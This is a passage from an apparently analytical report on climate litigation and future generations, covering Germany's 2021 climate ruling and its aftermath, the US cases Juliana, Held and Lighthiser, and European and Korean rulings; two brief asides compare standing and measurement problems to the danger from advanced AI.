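Critics object to where the judges found the temperature limit they applied. Article 20a mentions no temperature. The judges took the Paris limit from the opening section of the 2019 Act, which names it as the Act's basis, and treated it as the constitution's current climate goal (paragraphs 208 to 213). This reasoning can look circular, because the judges used one sentence of an ordinary law to find other parts of the same law unconstitutional. The Paris Agreement also leaves each country to decide its own cuts.

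The judges answered the charge of circularity by arguing that the constitution leaves it to parliament to make an open-ended duty specific, and that parliament had done so. Parliament may choose a different goal, but it must do so in a debate the public can follow, not by hiding a looser allowance in an annex. It would also have to justify a weaker goal, for example with solid evidence that warming is less harmful than scientists fear.

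This seems a fair answer, since a court can reasonably hold parliament to a goal until parliament announces another. The national carbon budget is easier to criticize, because neither the constitution nor the treaty sets Germany's share at 1.1%. The judges admitted this and did not enforce the figure as a ceiling, but they still relied on it to find that freedom was at risk. The method also needs a quantity that can be measured and used up, and nobody has one for the danger from advanced AI.

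Another objection is that the court took over parliament's job, since how fast an economy should change, and at whose expense, is a political question. The judges answered in paragraph 206 that Article 20a is meant as a counterweight to ordinary politics, because politicians think in election cycles and the people whom climate change will affect most cannot vote yet. The duty in Article 20a would not bind parliament if parliament alone decided what it meant.

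The outcome is a better defence than this argument, because the judges left the 55% target and the Paris limit in place and moved decisions on later emissions from the government to the elected legislature.

However, the judges built much of the winning argument themselves. They acknowledged in paragraph 127 that only one of the four complaints had explicitly linked the later burdens to freedom in general, but they examined the point in all four. The limits of the idea are also unclear, since public debt and pensions push burdens onto the young too. In paragraph 122 the judges cited the court's own rulings on the euro rescue as related cases. The best available limit is probably irreversibility, since a later parliament can renegotiate a pension but has no practical way to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale.

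Another weakness is that the argument assumes later governments will obey the constitution. If they let the climate warm, people would keep their freedom to emit, and the predicted restrictions would never come. The judges dealt with this by treating the duty to stop warming as binding law. That works as legal reasoning, but it means the complainants won because of restrictions a future government might never impose.

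### The amended Act and later rulings

Parliament amended the Act in the summer of 2021, well before the deadline, and did more than the court had asked. It raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and brought the date for neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. It also set yearly reduction targets for the 2030s.

The court soon rejected attempts to extend the ruling. In 2022 a three-judge panel rejected complaints by young people against several German states for lacking adequate climate laws, reasoning that no state had its own carbon budget to use up. Later that year another panel rejected a complaint about the lack of a general motorway speed limit, because the complainants had not adequately shown how this would restrict their freedom later. Campaigners also used the budget argument in civil suits against German carmakers.

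Parliament weakened the Act in an amendment that took effect on 17 July 2024. The main targets stayed, but the government no longer has to keep each sector within its own limit every year. It adds up emissions across all sectors and several years, and has to take corrective action only if official projections show two years in a row that the total will exceed the limit. The environmental association Deutsche Umwelthilfe argued in *FAQ zur Verfassungsbeschwerde zum Klimaschutzgesetz* (2024) that the Act no longer met the court's 2021 requirements.

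Several groups went back to the Constitutional Court. Rechtsanwälte Günther (2024), a Hamburg law firm, filed one complaint for the winners of the coastal case, including Neubauer, and more than 50,000 other people. Greenpeace and Germanwatch joined as complainants in their own right, so the court may have to reconsider its refusal to hear associations.

*Zukunftsklage* (2025), a letter from the law firm Rechtsanwälte Günther to the complainants, reported that the case was still pending and that the firm could not say when the court would decide. The letter has the wrong year on it and came with a brief of 12 March 2026. According to the firm, the government argued that nobody can derive a national budget from the Paris Agreement, that much of the responsibility lies with the EU and international bodies, and that parliament has wide discretion.

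The brief also cites the Advisory Council's newer estimate that Germany has used up its share of the budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. Its share for 1.75°C would last until 2033 if emissions fell in a straight line. The lawyers therefore concede that the task is no longer to spread a remaining budget fairly over time, as it was in 2021. They want the court to require a strict justification for every decision that allows further emissions. That would give judges far more control over policy than the 2021 order did. But if the court rejects the idea, the 2021 right may protect little, because it was designed to share out a remaining budget.

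On 31 March 2025 the Federal Administrative Court suspended a climate case to wait for the Constitutional Court's ruling on the amended Act (Omnilex, 2025).

The state's clearest defeat since 2021 was under the statute rather than the constitution. In May 2024 the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg ruled for Deutsche Umwelthilfe that the government's 2023 climate programme was too weak to meet the Act's binding targets, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits. On 29 January 2026 the Federal Administrative Court rejected the government's appeal and required the programme to include every measure needed for the 65% emissions cut by 2030. It found a gap of 200 million tonnes, according to osna.fm's *German Court Orders Government to Expand 2023 Climate Plan*.

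An association could win that case because it was enforcing a statute in the administrative courts, where it did not need a basic right of its own. Three individuals had joined the suit and then withdrawn, according to the copy of the judgment in Omnilex (2026). The judges did not need to discuss future generations or freedom over time, because parliament had set a numerical target and a duty to plan for it, and the government's plan fell short. *Netto Null als Dogma*, a commentary by the Marburg law professor Müller-Franken, criticises the judgment and in its title accuses courts of ignoring economic growth and social peace. That complaint is better addressed to parliament, which chose the target and could change it, although the 2021 order would require parliament to justify a weaker one.

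The government's conduct remained in dispute after the complainants won. In a parallel complaint about missing measures, especially in transport, Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026) told the Constitutional Court in March that the government had weakened or reversed measures included in earlier projections.

New complaints followed in the autumn. Kirchner's *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz* (2026) reported on 1 October that four young tenants and Deutsche Umwelthilfe were challenging a new buildings law, which they said would allow fossil-fuel heating for decades. On 30 November the environmental association BUND and others announced a complaint against three laws, including one on carbon storage. BUND was one of the two associations whose complaint the court had dismissed in its landmark ruling of 2021, while the individuals who had complained alongside it won. Rhein-Zeitung's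 *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026) nevertheless credited BUND and other plaintiffs with that ruling.

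## Why did Juliana v. United States fail when Held v. Montana succeeded?

In *Juliana v. United States*, young Americans asked a federal court to order the government to plan a phase-out of fossil fuels. An appeals court dismissed the case in January 2020 because two of its three judges thought no federal court had the power to give such an order. In *Held v. Montana*, young people asked a state court to strike down a law that stopped officials from considering climate change when reviewing new projects. They won in 2023 and again on appeal in 2024. The Montana plaintiffs could rely on a right in their state constitution, they challenged a single statute, and the remedy they won needed little further work from the judge.

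### The Juliana complaint

The Juliana plaintiffs filed their complaint in Oregon on 12 August 2015, according to a timeline by Noonan. They were twenty-one young people, the activist group Earth Guardians and a party called "future generations". The climate scientist James Hansen acted as guardian for the future generations, as an adult does for a child in court. He was also the guardian of a living plaintiff, his granddaughter Sophie.

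The Juliana plaintiffs accused the federal government of promoting fossil fuels for more than fifty years while knowing that they would destabilize the climate. They objected to the combined effect of many decisions, without claiming that any one permit or tax break was illegal. These decisions included leases for 107 coal tracts and 95,000 oil and gas wells, $14.8 billion in support for petroleum projects abroad, and tax subsidies for buying inefficient cars.

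The Juliana plaintiffs' main claim relied on the due process clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Judges have long read such clauses to protect some fundamental rights that the US Constitution does not list, such as the right to marry. The plaintiffs wanted judges to add a right to a stable climate. They also made a claim under the public trust doctrine and two other constitutional claims, about equal protection and unlisted rights.

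The Juliana plaintiffs asked for a declaration that the government was violating their rights, an inventory of the country's emissions, and an enforceable national plan to "phase out fossil fuel emissions and draw down excess atmospheric CO2".

### The 2016 ruling

The government and three industry associations asked the court to dismiss *Juliana*. Magistrate Judge Thomas Coffin recommended letting it go ahead in his *Findings & Recommendation* (2016), and District Judge Ann Aiken agreed on 10 November 2016.

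The industry associations argued that a judge could not set an emissions level without weighing the economy against the environment, which is a job for politicians. In *Juliana v. United States*, Aiken (2016) replied that the plaintiffs were asking only for a level low enough to remedy their injuries, not the best possible level. She compared this to a federal court order that made California reduce its prison population to 137.5% of the prisons' design capacity. She also noted that most of the plaintiffs were too young to vote and had to depend on others to protect their political interests.

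On injury, Aiken described the harm to individual plaintiffs. Jayden F., a thirteen-year-old from Louisiana, stepped out of bed one morning in August 2016 into ankle-deep floodwater, which later mixed with sewage. Her family stayed in the house for weeks because they had nowhere else to go. The government objected that the plaintiffs had no particular stake because climate change harms everybody. Aiken answered that the number of people harmed does not matter as long as the harm to the plaintiff is concrete.

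Judge Ann Aiken accepted the due process claim and recognized a right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life". No federal court had recognized such a right before.

### Why the appeals court dismissed the case

The government spent two years trying to stop the trial. The Supreme Court refused to step in but called the breadth of the claims "striking", and Aiken reluctantly let the government appeal before trial. On 17 January 2020, the Ninth Circuit voted 2–1 to dismiss *Juliana v. United States*, with Judge Andrew Hurwitz writing for himself and Judge Mary Murguia.

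Hurwitz accepted most of the plaintiffs' factual claims, which the government had largely not disputed. He also found enough evidence of injury and causation to get past the first two parts of the standing test. One plaintiff had left her home on the Navajo Reservation because of water shortages, and another had repeatedly evacuated a coastal house. Causation was at least open to argument, since the United States produced about 15% of world emissions and about a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters.

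Juliana failed on redressability, which requires that a court order be substantially likely to lessen the plaintiffs' injuries and that the court have the power to issue it.

Hurwitz doubted that the plaintiffs met the first requirement, and he relied on their own experts to explain why. The experts had not shown that ending every federal programme in the complaint would stop carbon dioxide from rising, because many emissions were decades old or came from private and foreign sources. They thought the country needed to transform its whole energy system, from lighting to aircraft. Stronger evidence of how serious the problem was therefore made any single court order seem less likely to help the plaintiffs.

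Hurwitz based the decision on the second requirement, not on that doubt. An effective plan would involve choices such as how much to spend on public transport and how quickly to move to renewable energy, and he thought the Constitution left those choices to Congress and the president. The plaintiffs replied that the government could choose the policies itself. Hurwitz answered that a judge would still have to decide whether the plan was good enough and supervise it for many decades.

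Hurwitz also wanted a legal standard for judging the plan. In 2019 the Supreme Court had ruled that federal courts could not decide challenges to partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, because it found no clear and manageable test. Hurwitz thought a climate plan would be at least as hard to judge. The plaintiffs' experts said the atmosphere should contain 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, but it already held more than 410, and the experts could not explain how a court order would lower the concentration.

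He also thought a declaration without a plan might comfort the plaintiffs but would not by itself reduce their injuries.

Fourteen months after the Juliana ruling, German judges ordered the kind of plan that Judge Hurwitz thought a court could not supervise. They could hold parliament to the temperature limit it had set, whereas Congress had set none.

### Judge Staton's answer

Judge Josephine Staton dissented, comparing the government to one that sees an asteroid approaching and shuts down the country's only defences.

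Staton based the claim on what she called the perpetuity principle, that the Constitution does not allow the government to wilfully destroy the nation. No clause states this, so she inferred it from the president's oath, the preamble's promise of liberty to "our Posterity", and the views of George Washington and Abraham Lincoln. She argued that people cannot enjoy any other right if the country no longer exists. She therefore treated people not yet born as part of what the Constitution is for, but not as holders of rights.

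In her Juliana dissent, Judge Staton limited the perpetuity principle so that it wouldn't cover ordinary pollution. It would apply only to a threat that endangered the country's existence, had a point of no return, and was at least partly caused by the government.

If the injury is crossing a point of no return, an order that delays the crossing provides some remedy, even if the climate keeps warming. Staton relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 case in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the refusal of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate car emissions. The justices had reasoned that cutting American emissions would slow global warming whatever other countries did. Hurwitz distinguished that case because a state had brought it to enforce a procedural right, for which the test is looser. Lifson and Bustos (2020) sided with Staton on the blog *Legal Planet*, arguing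 that the majority's reasoning seemed inconsistent with the Supreme Court's.

To argue that the court had the power to act, Staton pointed to federal judges' orders that desegregated schools and reformed whole state prison systems. Those cases were also complicated and took years.

Judge Staton, who dissented in Juliana, has the better argument on whether an order would help, since the Supreme Court had accepted a small reduction in risk as enough. Her argument about the courts' power is weaker. Judges who desegregated schools could tell whether a school was still segregated, but scientists do not agree on exactly where the climate's point of no return lies, and she gave no measure for it. Judge Hurwitz made this objection and also argued that if the injury is the end of the republic, it falls on all citizens equally, so no individual has the particular stake that standing requires. Anyone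 who sued over human extinction from AI would face the same obstacle.

### The unborn plaintiffs

No court ruled on whether the future generations in *Juliana* had standing. Aiken needed only one plaintiff with standing, and she relied on the injuries of the named young people. The appeals judges also noted that one injured plaintiff was enough. They ordered her to dismiss the whole case, including the claim for future generations, for a reason unrelated to whether the plaintiffs had been born.

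The government raised doubts about whether Hansen could represent future generations. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (2018), which asked the Supreme Court to stop the case, referred to "a guardian purporting to represent future generations". Because the case also had living plaintiffs, as *Oposa* did, no court had to decide whether he could, so *Juliana* is not a precedent either way.

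### How Juliana ended

The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint to concentrate on a declaration and dropped the demand for a national plan. On 29 December 2023, Judge Aiken again refused to dismiss *Juliana v. United States* (Aiken, 2023). The Biden administration then asked the appeals court to intervene, and on 1 May 2024 three judges ordered Aiken to dismiss the case, which she did (Fortune, 2024).

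On 24 March 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear the plaintiffs' appeal, ending the case without a trial. Kelsey Juliana, the first-named plaintiff, was by then a 29-year-old teacher, according to the ABA Journal's *Climate change case that 'ignited a movement' ends*.

Some lawyers saw hope in the 2020 ruling. Hayes and Peltz (2020) pointed out in *Silver Linings in the 9th Circuit's Juliana Decision* that Hurwitz had avoided calling climate change a political question, which would have closed the Ninth Circuit's courts to all such constitutional claims. They expected later plaintiffs to build on what he had said about injury and causation, but the Ninth Circuit has since used *Juliana* to reject two more cases brought by young people.

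### Held v. Montana

Montana's 1972 constitution lists a clean and healthful environment among everyone's inalienable rights. A separate article requires the state and each person to maintain and improve that environment "for present and future generations". The reference to future generations is therefore part of a duty, not of the right itself. In 1999 the state's Supreme Court held, in a dispute over arsenic in water from a gold-mining project, that these provisions are meant to prevent harm, so Montanans can sue before serious environmental damage occurs.

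Sixteen young people, all living, sued Montana in March 2020. At first they also asked for a court-supervised plan to cut emissions. Judge Kathy Seeley rejected that request in 2021 because she thought it would involve her in policy decisions. Before the trial, the legislature repealed the state energy policy, which they had also challenged.

The remaining dispute was over the Montana Environmental Policy Act, which requires state agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. An amendment barred the agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions and their effects on the climate. The legislature made this ban explicit in spring 2023, weeks before the trial.

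At the trial in Helena in June 2023, the plaintiffs described smoke, heat, drought and floods, and scientists linked these to fossil fuels and explained why children are especially vulnerable. The state called few witnesses and did not call its own climate expert, so the plaintiffs' detailed evidence was mostly unanswered when Seeley ruled for them on 14 August 2023. She found that every additional tonne of emissions made their injuries worse, and that officials could refuse or change permits if the law let them consider the climate. She struck down the ban, along with a provision that limited what courts could do about reviews that ignored greenhouse gases.

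The state argued on appeal that Montana's emissions were too small to matter and that the plaintiffs should have challenged a particular permit. The Montana Supreme Court rejected both arguments, six to one, on 18 December 2024. It held that the right to a clean and healthful environment includes a stable climate system. Justice Jim Rice dissented because he thought the plaintiffs had attacked a law in the abstract and had not shown an injury that set them apart from other people.

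The ruling requires officials to consider emissions but does not require them to refuse any project. In May 2025 Governor Greg Gianforte signed several bills that rewrote the review law. They allow agencies to make a limited assessment of greenhouse gases for some projects, and they stress that a review is procedural and does not decide whether a project gets a permit. Some of the *Held* plaintiffs have since challenged the new laws.

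### Which differences decided the outcome

*Held* itself provides the clearest evidence that the remedy mattered more than the text of the constitution in getting the case to trial. The plaintiffs had a written right from the start, yet Seeley rejected their request for a supervised plan, for much the same reason that Hurwitz gave in *Juliana*. They won on the part of the case where she could grant a remedy by declaring a provision invalid and forbidding officials to apply it.

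Montana's written right mattered more once a court reached the substance. In *Juliana*, Hurwitz assumed for the sake of argument that a right to a liveable climate existed, so its absence from the US Constitution was not the formal reason the plaintiffs lost. But they would have had to persuade higher courts to create that right, and the Supreme Court had already hinted that it was sceptical. Montana's judges only had to decide whether a right that voters had ratified in 1972 covered the climate.

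The narrow statute helped with both causation and the remedy. The plaintiffs could show that the legislature had forbidden officials to consider what was harming them, and striking out the ban removed that obstacle completely. In *Juliana* there was no single rule whose removal would have changed much. Montana's judges were also free to apply a looser test of standing than federal courts use, and they did not require the plaintiffs to show that winning would measurably cool the planet.

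The smaller request in *Held* also brought a smaller result. The plaintiffs won a requirement that officials study greenhouse gas emissions before making decisions, whereas a complete victory in *Juliana* would have required the government to transform the American economy.

### The public trust argument and the Hawaii settlement

The public trust claim in *Juliana* came closest to covering people not yet born, because a trustee has duties to future beneficiaries as well as present ones. In the best-known American public trust case, from 1892, the Supreme Court held that Illinois could not give the bed of Chicago's harbour to a railroad. Judges have traditionally used the doctrine to limit what states can do with navigable waters and the land under them.

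Climate plaintiffs have to extend the public trust doctrine to the atmosphere and, in a federal case, to the federal government. In *Alec L. v. Jackson*, an earlier suit by young people, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., refused in 2012 to apply the doctrine to the federal government, and an appeals court agreed in 2014. In *Juliana*, Judge Aiken disagreed and let the claim proceed in 2016. She avoided deciding whether the doctrine covers the atmosphere by relying on the territorial sea, the strip of ocean along the coast, which emissions also damage. The Ninth Circuit dismissed *Juliana* without ruling on the trust claim.

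Kelsey Juliana had also made the public trust argument in Oregon's own courts, in *Chernaik v. Brown*. In October 2020, the Oregon Supreme Court ruled against her and her fellow plaintiff, holding that the public trust doctrine does not require the state to protect trust resources from climate change as a private trustee must protect property.

The argument has gone furthest in Hawaii, where the state holds public natural resources in trust for the people under its constitution. The constitution also requires the state to conserve them for present and future generations and gives each person a right to a clean and healthful environment. In *Navahine v. Hawaii Department of Transportation*, thirteen young people argued that the department was breaking these duties by building for cars and trucks. The state settled in June 2024, days before the trial. According to The Independent's *A decadelong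 climate lawsuit saw plaintiffs grow from childhood to adulthood*, Hawaii must reach zero emissions in transport by 2045, including ships and aircraft travelling between the islands, and the court will supervise this for 20 years.

Hurwitz had thought that decades of court supervision were beyond a judge's role, but Hawaii's government agreed to them. This was fairly easy because the legislature had already adopted a 2045 target for the whole economy. But a settlement sets no precedent, and no court decided whether Hawaii had violated its trust. OPB (2025), Oregon's public broadcaster, overstated the result when it wrote that *Navahine* had led to a decision affirming the plaintiffs' constitutional rights.

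### Lighthiser v. Trump

After *Juliana*, Our Children's Trust tried a narrower federal case. In May 2025 twenty-two young people, including Rikki Held, sued over three executive orders in which President Trump had declared an energy emergency and told agencies to expand fossil fuels, including coal. They asked the court to stop agencies from carrying out the orders and did not ask for a climate plan.

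Several plaintiffs in *Lighthiser v. Trump* testified in September 2025 about asthma, wildfire smoke and forced evacuations, according to University College Cork's database entry on the case. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Public Justice (2026) wrote that the judge, Dana Christensen, found "overwhelming evidence" of harm and concluded that the challenged executive orders would add 205 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2027 and 510 million by 2035. He still dismissed the case in October 2025, "reluctantly", according to *Federal Court Dismisses Youth Climate Lawsuit Challenging Trump Executive Orders* (Drew, 2026).

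In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, on 2 June 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously agreed with him. They went further against the plaintiffs than Hurwitz had, rejecting causation as well as redressability. The orders only told agencies to pursue broad goals within existing law, so an agency might have approved the same mine or cancelled the same rule without them. For the same reason, blocking the orders might change nothing.

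The judges also thought the injunction would be unworkable. Whenever an agency promoted coal or sped up a permit, a court would have to decide whether it was acting on the forbidden orders or for some other, lawful reason. The plaintiffs also wanted to reverse staff cuts, cancelled research grants and even changes to the wording of government websites. The judges told them to challenge agency decisions one at a time, as Congress had provided.

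These cases leave federal plaintiffs in a difficult position. In an earlier case about five oil refineries in Washington State, the Ninth Circuit found the refineries' effect on the climate too small to detect, so the plaintiffs failed on causation. The *Juliana* plaintiffs avoided that problem by challenging fifty years of policy, but they asked for more than a court could order. The *Lighthiser* plaintiffs brought a challenge broader than the refinery case and narrower than *Juliana*, and it failed on both causation and the remedy.

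In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit also dismissed *G.B. v. EPA*, a suit by children over discounting, the practice of giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. The plaintiffs argued that this discriminated against young people and future generations. The judges did not reach that argument because they found that the plaintiffs lacked standing (Adler, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis*).

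On 10 August 2026 the full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Lighthiser*. The June decision in the case was unpublished, so it does not bind later judges, but it is a good guide to how they are likely to apply *Juliana*. The usual ninety-day period for petitioning the Supreme Court ended in November, and no petition had been reported by early December 2026.

Instead, sixteen of the plaintiffs and five other young people filed a new case, *Lighthiser v. EPA*, in a different appeals court on 16 November. *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA* (Drugmand, 2026) described it as even narrower. It challenges the EPA's September 2026 repeal of most of a rule limiting carbon dioxide from power plants. The petitioners say the repeal violates their rights to life and liberty, and their lawyers estimate that it will add more carbon dioxide each year than California or Australia emits from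 energy. The new case follows the advice to challenge one decision at a time. It is also much smaller than *Juliana*, because a win would only restore a rule that the agency wrote in 2024.

### The critics' case

Critics say these lawsuits ask judges to make policy. On the day of the final *Held* ruling in 2024, Governor Gianforte said the court had stepped "outside of its lane" and taken over the legislature's work, and he predicted endless lawsuits and higher energy bills (Montana Governor's Office, *Gov. Gianforte Statement on Held v. Montana Ruling*). The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argued in 2020 that precedent required courts to dismiss *Juliana* and that the Supreme Court had made clear its low opinion of the case.

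This criticism is persuasive against the original demand in *Juliana*. A judge supervising a national energy plan would have had to weigh jobs, prices and military needs against emissions for decades, and voters could not have removed that judge. Party loyalty is an unlikely explanation for the later defeats, because Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden had each appointed one of the three judges who rejected *Lighthiser*.

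Staton replied that constitutional rights exist to put some matters beyond the reach of majorities. Aiken's point about age adds to this, since children cannot vote against policies that will affect them for longer than anyone else. Both arguments are reasons for a court to hear such cases, but neither gives a judge a way to decide how fast to close coal plants.

The criticism is weaker against *Held*. Montana's voters had ratified the right, and the judges only stopped the legislature from barring officials from considering a project's effects on the climate. They set no emissions target and closed no power plant. Politicians could still act on the subject, and they amended the law within five months. Gianforte's prediction of more lawsuits has proved partly right, but the legislature's new restrictions are one reason for them.

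## What have courts in Europe, Asia and international law held since 2019?

Courts in Europe and Asia have been more willing than American federal judges to rule that a government's climate policy is too weak. Between 2019 and 2024, the Dutch Supreme Court, Germany's Constitutional Court, the European Court of Human Rights and South Korea's Constitutional Court all ruled against a state on this ground. The judges relied on duties to people already alive. They often mentioned later generations, but mostly as a reason to examine politicians' decisions more closely.

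### Urgenda

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, and 886 individuals sued the Netherlands in 2013. The government had planned to cut emissions by 30% from 1990 levels by 2020, then weakened its target. In 2015 a district court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25%. The state lost two appeals, the second on 20 December 2019 in the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019).

The foundation's statutes commit it to a sustainable society, and the district court accepted that this let it defend the interests of future generations as well as living ones. The state objected on appeal, but the appeal court saw no need to decide the point because Dutch people now alive, especially the young, would suffer from climate change in their own lifetimes. The Supreme Court also based its ruling on the residents of the Netherlands. Dutch law lets a foundation sue for a group whose interests are similar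 enough to be treated together, and everyone in the country has much the same interest in avoiding dangerous warming. The district court had rejected the claims of the 886 individuals because they added nothing to the foundation's.

The Supreme Court based the state's duty on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect life and private and family life. It held that these articles require the state to act against a real and immediate risk, and that a risk can be immediate even if the harm is decades away, as long as it directly threatens the people concerned. The court rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, because each country is responsible for its own part and every reduction leaves more room in the world's carbon budget.

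Governments had accepted at climate conferences that developed countries' emissions cuts should be in the range of 25% to 40% by 2020. The court enforced the bottom of that range and left the choice of measures to the government. The state closed a coal plant in Amsterdam early to help it comply. Emissions in 2020 were roughly a quarter below the 1990 level, though the pandemic and a mild winter also contributed to the drop.

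Urgenda is still the clearest case of a court forcing a government to meet a specific emissions target by a specific date. Later generations mattered less in it than in any of the other cases, because the order concerned what the state had to do within twelve months.

### The older women of Switzerland

KlimaSeniorinnen ("senior women for climate") is a Swiss association with more than 2,000 members, whose average age is 73. The association and four women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming and that heatwaves endangered older women in particular. Swiss courts had refused to examine the complaint. On 9 April 2024, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, a panel of seventeen judges that hears the most important cases, ruled for the association in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). It found by sixteen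 votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8, and unanimously that the Swiss courts had denied the association access to a court.

The four women lost. The court accepted their evidence that older women are more likely to fall ill or die in hot weather, but held that belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough to meet its strict test for climate victims. Three of the women described difficulties during heatwaves and supplied medical records, but the judges found that none of them had a critical condition that ordinary precautions, or the adaptation measures available in Switzerland, could not relieve. The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat.

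The judges feared that a looser test would upset the separation of powers, but they acknowledged in paragraph 484 that a very strict one could leave even an obvious failure by a government unexamined. They therefore opened a separate route for associations. An association may bring a climate case if it meets three conditions:

- it is lawfully established in the country or has standing to act there;
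- its statutes commit it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, which can include defending them against climate change;
- it is genuinely qualified to represent people in that country who face specific threats from climate change to their lives, health or well-being.

The association does not have to show that any of its members would qualify as a victim on her own, so KlimaSeniorinnen could win on behalf of women whose own complaints the court had refused to hear.

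This looks odd, and Judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter on Article 8, thought the majority had gone well beyond what the Convention allows. The majority's best argument is that climate cases are expensive and technical and affect far more people than the applicants, so a body with members, statutes and published accounts is a better party than whichever citizen happens to apply first. But the new rule comes close to allowing the public-interest lawsuits that the court says it does not accept. The judges tied the rule to the "specific considerations relating to climate change", so associations concerned with other dangers cannot assume it covers them.

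### What the court said about later generations

In paragraph 420, the court wrote that states' legal obligations under the Convention extend to "those individuals currently alive" within their jurisdiction. The association's statutes say that it also acts for future generations, but the judges gave it standing to represent its members and other affected individuals.

Concern for future generations nevertheless affected the reasoning at several points. The judges noted that people born later will probably bear a growing burden from today's failures and cannot take part in today's decisions. Politicians may therefore put short-term interests first, which the judges treated as an additional justification for judicial review. They used a similar argument to let associations bring cases, since this may be one of the few ways to give a voice to people at a political disadvantage. In paragraph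 549, they required states to act immediately and set intermediate targets, partly "to avoid a disproportionate burden on future generations".

This last passage resembles the German ruling on freedom over time, but that ruling protected people from harsh climate laws. The European judges read Article 8 as including a right to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change on life, health, well-being and quality of life.

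The court then gave states little latitude over their climate goals and a great deal over the means. It will check whether a government has:

- set a date for carbon neutrality and quantified the emissions that remain until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method;
- set intermediate targets and pathways;
- shown evidence that it is meeting them;
- kept the targets up to date;
- acted in good time and consistently.

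A failure on one of these points is not necessarily a violation, because the court makes an overall assessment. Switzerland failed on several. It had not quantified its remaining emissions, had missed its 2020 target, and had no targets in law for the years immediately after 2024.

The judges also relaxed the usual test of causation. Switzerland's emissions are a small part of the world's, so nobody could prove that the women would have been safe if Switzerland had done more. The court required only that the state had failed to take reasonable measures that could have reduced the risk. In *Lighthiser*, by contrast, American judges asked whether blocking the president's orders would change anything.

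### What Switzerland had to do

The European Court of Human Rights seldom tells a state exactly how to comply, and it set no emissions figure here. It left Switzerland to choose its measures, supervised by the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states. In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations criticising the judgment and saying the country was already doing enough. The government took much the same view that August, though it continued to report to the Committee.

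The Committee has accepted much of what Switzerland reported. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the Committee noted that the country had set goals and a timetable for reaching net zero by 2050 and had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". It also invited Switzerland to consider an independent body to monitor climate policy, and decided to return to the case in 2026. The women therefore obtained a clearer national plan, but probably little change in Swiss emissions.

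In October 2025 the court applied its new rules to the Norwegian oil licences and found no violation. It again refused the individual applicants and admitted the associations. It accepted that Norway could postpone assessing the emissions from burning the oil, provided that the assessment was thorough, took place before production began and gave the public a say.

### The Portuguese children

On the day the court ruled against Switzerland, it rejected *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*. Six young Portuguese had applied directly to Strasbourg in 2020, after the deadly forest fires of 2017. They argued that the emissions of every state they sued, including Germany, Russia and Turkey, added to the heat and fires they lived with. Because they would spend most of their lives in a warmer climate, they were closer than the Swiss women to the usual picture of a plaintiff representing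 future generations.

The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the applicants' rights had been violated. A state's duties under the Convention normally cover people on its territory or under its control, and the applicants lived in Portugal. They argued that climate change justified an exception, since a state's emissions harm people everywhere. The court rejected this because the exception would have no clear limit and would make each state answerable to people almost anywhere in the world. The claim against Portugal failed because the applicants had not taken their case to the Portuguese courts first, as the Convention requires.

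The court found no duty, ordered nothing and did not decide whether the six were victims. A commentary from the University of Auckland describes this case and *Carême*, a French mayor's complaint decided on the same day, as inadmissible on procedural grounds. But the ruling on territory means that a person in Lisbon cannot use the Convention against the government of a country whose emissions are much larger than Portugal's, and the same would presumably apply to any other danger that one country creates for people in another.

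### South Korea's embryo plaintiff

The Korean litigation began in March 2020 with a complaint by nineteen members of a youth climate group. The Constitutional Court later combined it with three others, for a total of 255 plaintiffs, according to Down To Earth's *Top South Korean court rules country's climate targets 'unconstitutional'*. The best-known plaintiff, whose supporters called him Woodpecker, had not been born when he joined a complaint filed on 13 June 2022. They described him as a twenty-week-old embryo at the time. The Constitutional Court of Korea (2024), in an unofficial English translation by the campaign group Plan 1.5, uses "fetus", the correct medical term at that stage.

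Woodpecker drew newspaper attention, but the judges did not have to decide whether he could sue before birth, because he was born on 6 October 2022, almost two years before the ruling. The court corrected his name in the record. His case would have had little bearing on future generations in general anyway. The Korean court had held in 2008 that a fetus has a right to life, but a fetus is a particular individual with parents who can speak for it, unlike somebody who may be conceived in 2070.

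On 29 August 2024 the court upheld South Korea's 2030 target, a 40% cut in emissions from the 2018 level. The complainants argued that the country would use up its share, by population, of the carbon budget for 1.5°C by about 2025. The judges answered that there was no agreed method of dividing the budget between countries, so they could not hold the legislature to any one method. They also observed that 40% was slightly more than the 37.5% needed by 2030 on a straight line from the 2018 level to zero in 2050.

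However, the law contained no figures for 2031 to 2049. It required the government to review its targets every five years and not to weaken them, but it set no minimum pace, so a government under pressure from industry could put off most of the work. The judges held that this shifted an excessive burden to the future. They were unanimous on this point, according to Solutions for Our Climate, a Korean campaign group.

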